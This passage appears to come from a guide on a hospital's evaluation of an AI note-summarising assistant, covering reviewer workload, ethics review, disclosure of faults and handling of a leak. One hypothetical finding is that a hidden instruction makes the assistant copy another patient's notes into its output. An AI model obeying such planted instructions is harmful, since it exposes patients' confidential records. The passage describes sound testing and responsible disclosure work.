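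The choice of workspace is reasonable even though an outside company might store the 200 test notes for some time, because staff would send that company thousands of notes under the same contract once the assistant was in daily use. A contract that can't protect the test notes would also be inadequate for daily use. The attacks, however, use only invented notes, because the company's software may flag attacks and keep them much longer.

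Clinicians at the hospital are the best reviewers because they know its abbreviations and already owe its patients confidentiality. They should still open only the notes assigned to them. Including 50 second readings, they have 250 checks to do, which take about 63 hours at 15 minutes each. A hospital can manage that, but the time required is a good reason not to use more notes than necessary. The second readings show how often two clinicians disagree about whether an omission matters.

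The written confirmation from the ethics committee's staff is a precaution. As the MRCT Center points out, the test may become research if the hospital later wants to apply its lessons more widely. The Belmont Report favours review of any activity with an element of research. If the hospital decides halfway through to compare five assistants and publish general conclusions, it should go back to the committee before continuing.

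Suppose the test finds two faults. The assistant often omits medicines that a doctor started on the patient's last day, and a hidden instruction can make it include text from another patient's notes. The hospital should tell the vendor about both faults and immediately warn other hospitals about the missing medicines, since their patients may be at risk now. It can keep the details of the hidden instruction private for perhaps 90 days, so that the vendor can fix the fault before attackers learn the method.

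Suppose a reviewer emails 12 drafts to an engineer at the vendor who isn't allowed to see them. The hospital stops work on the real notes and blocks the reviewer's access. It asks the engineer to delete the email without forwarding it, and gets written confirmation from the vendor that no backup copies remain. The privacy officer lists the affected drafts by number and checks whether HIPAA requires the hospital to notify the patients.

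Even if it does not, the hospital should probably tell the patients when the engineer has read the drafts. The letter may worry some patients more than the leak warrants, but they know better than the hospital whether this engineer is a stranger or a neighbour. The reviewers can continue with invented notes while the privacy officer finds out how the drafts left the workspace.
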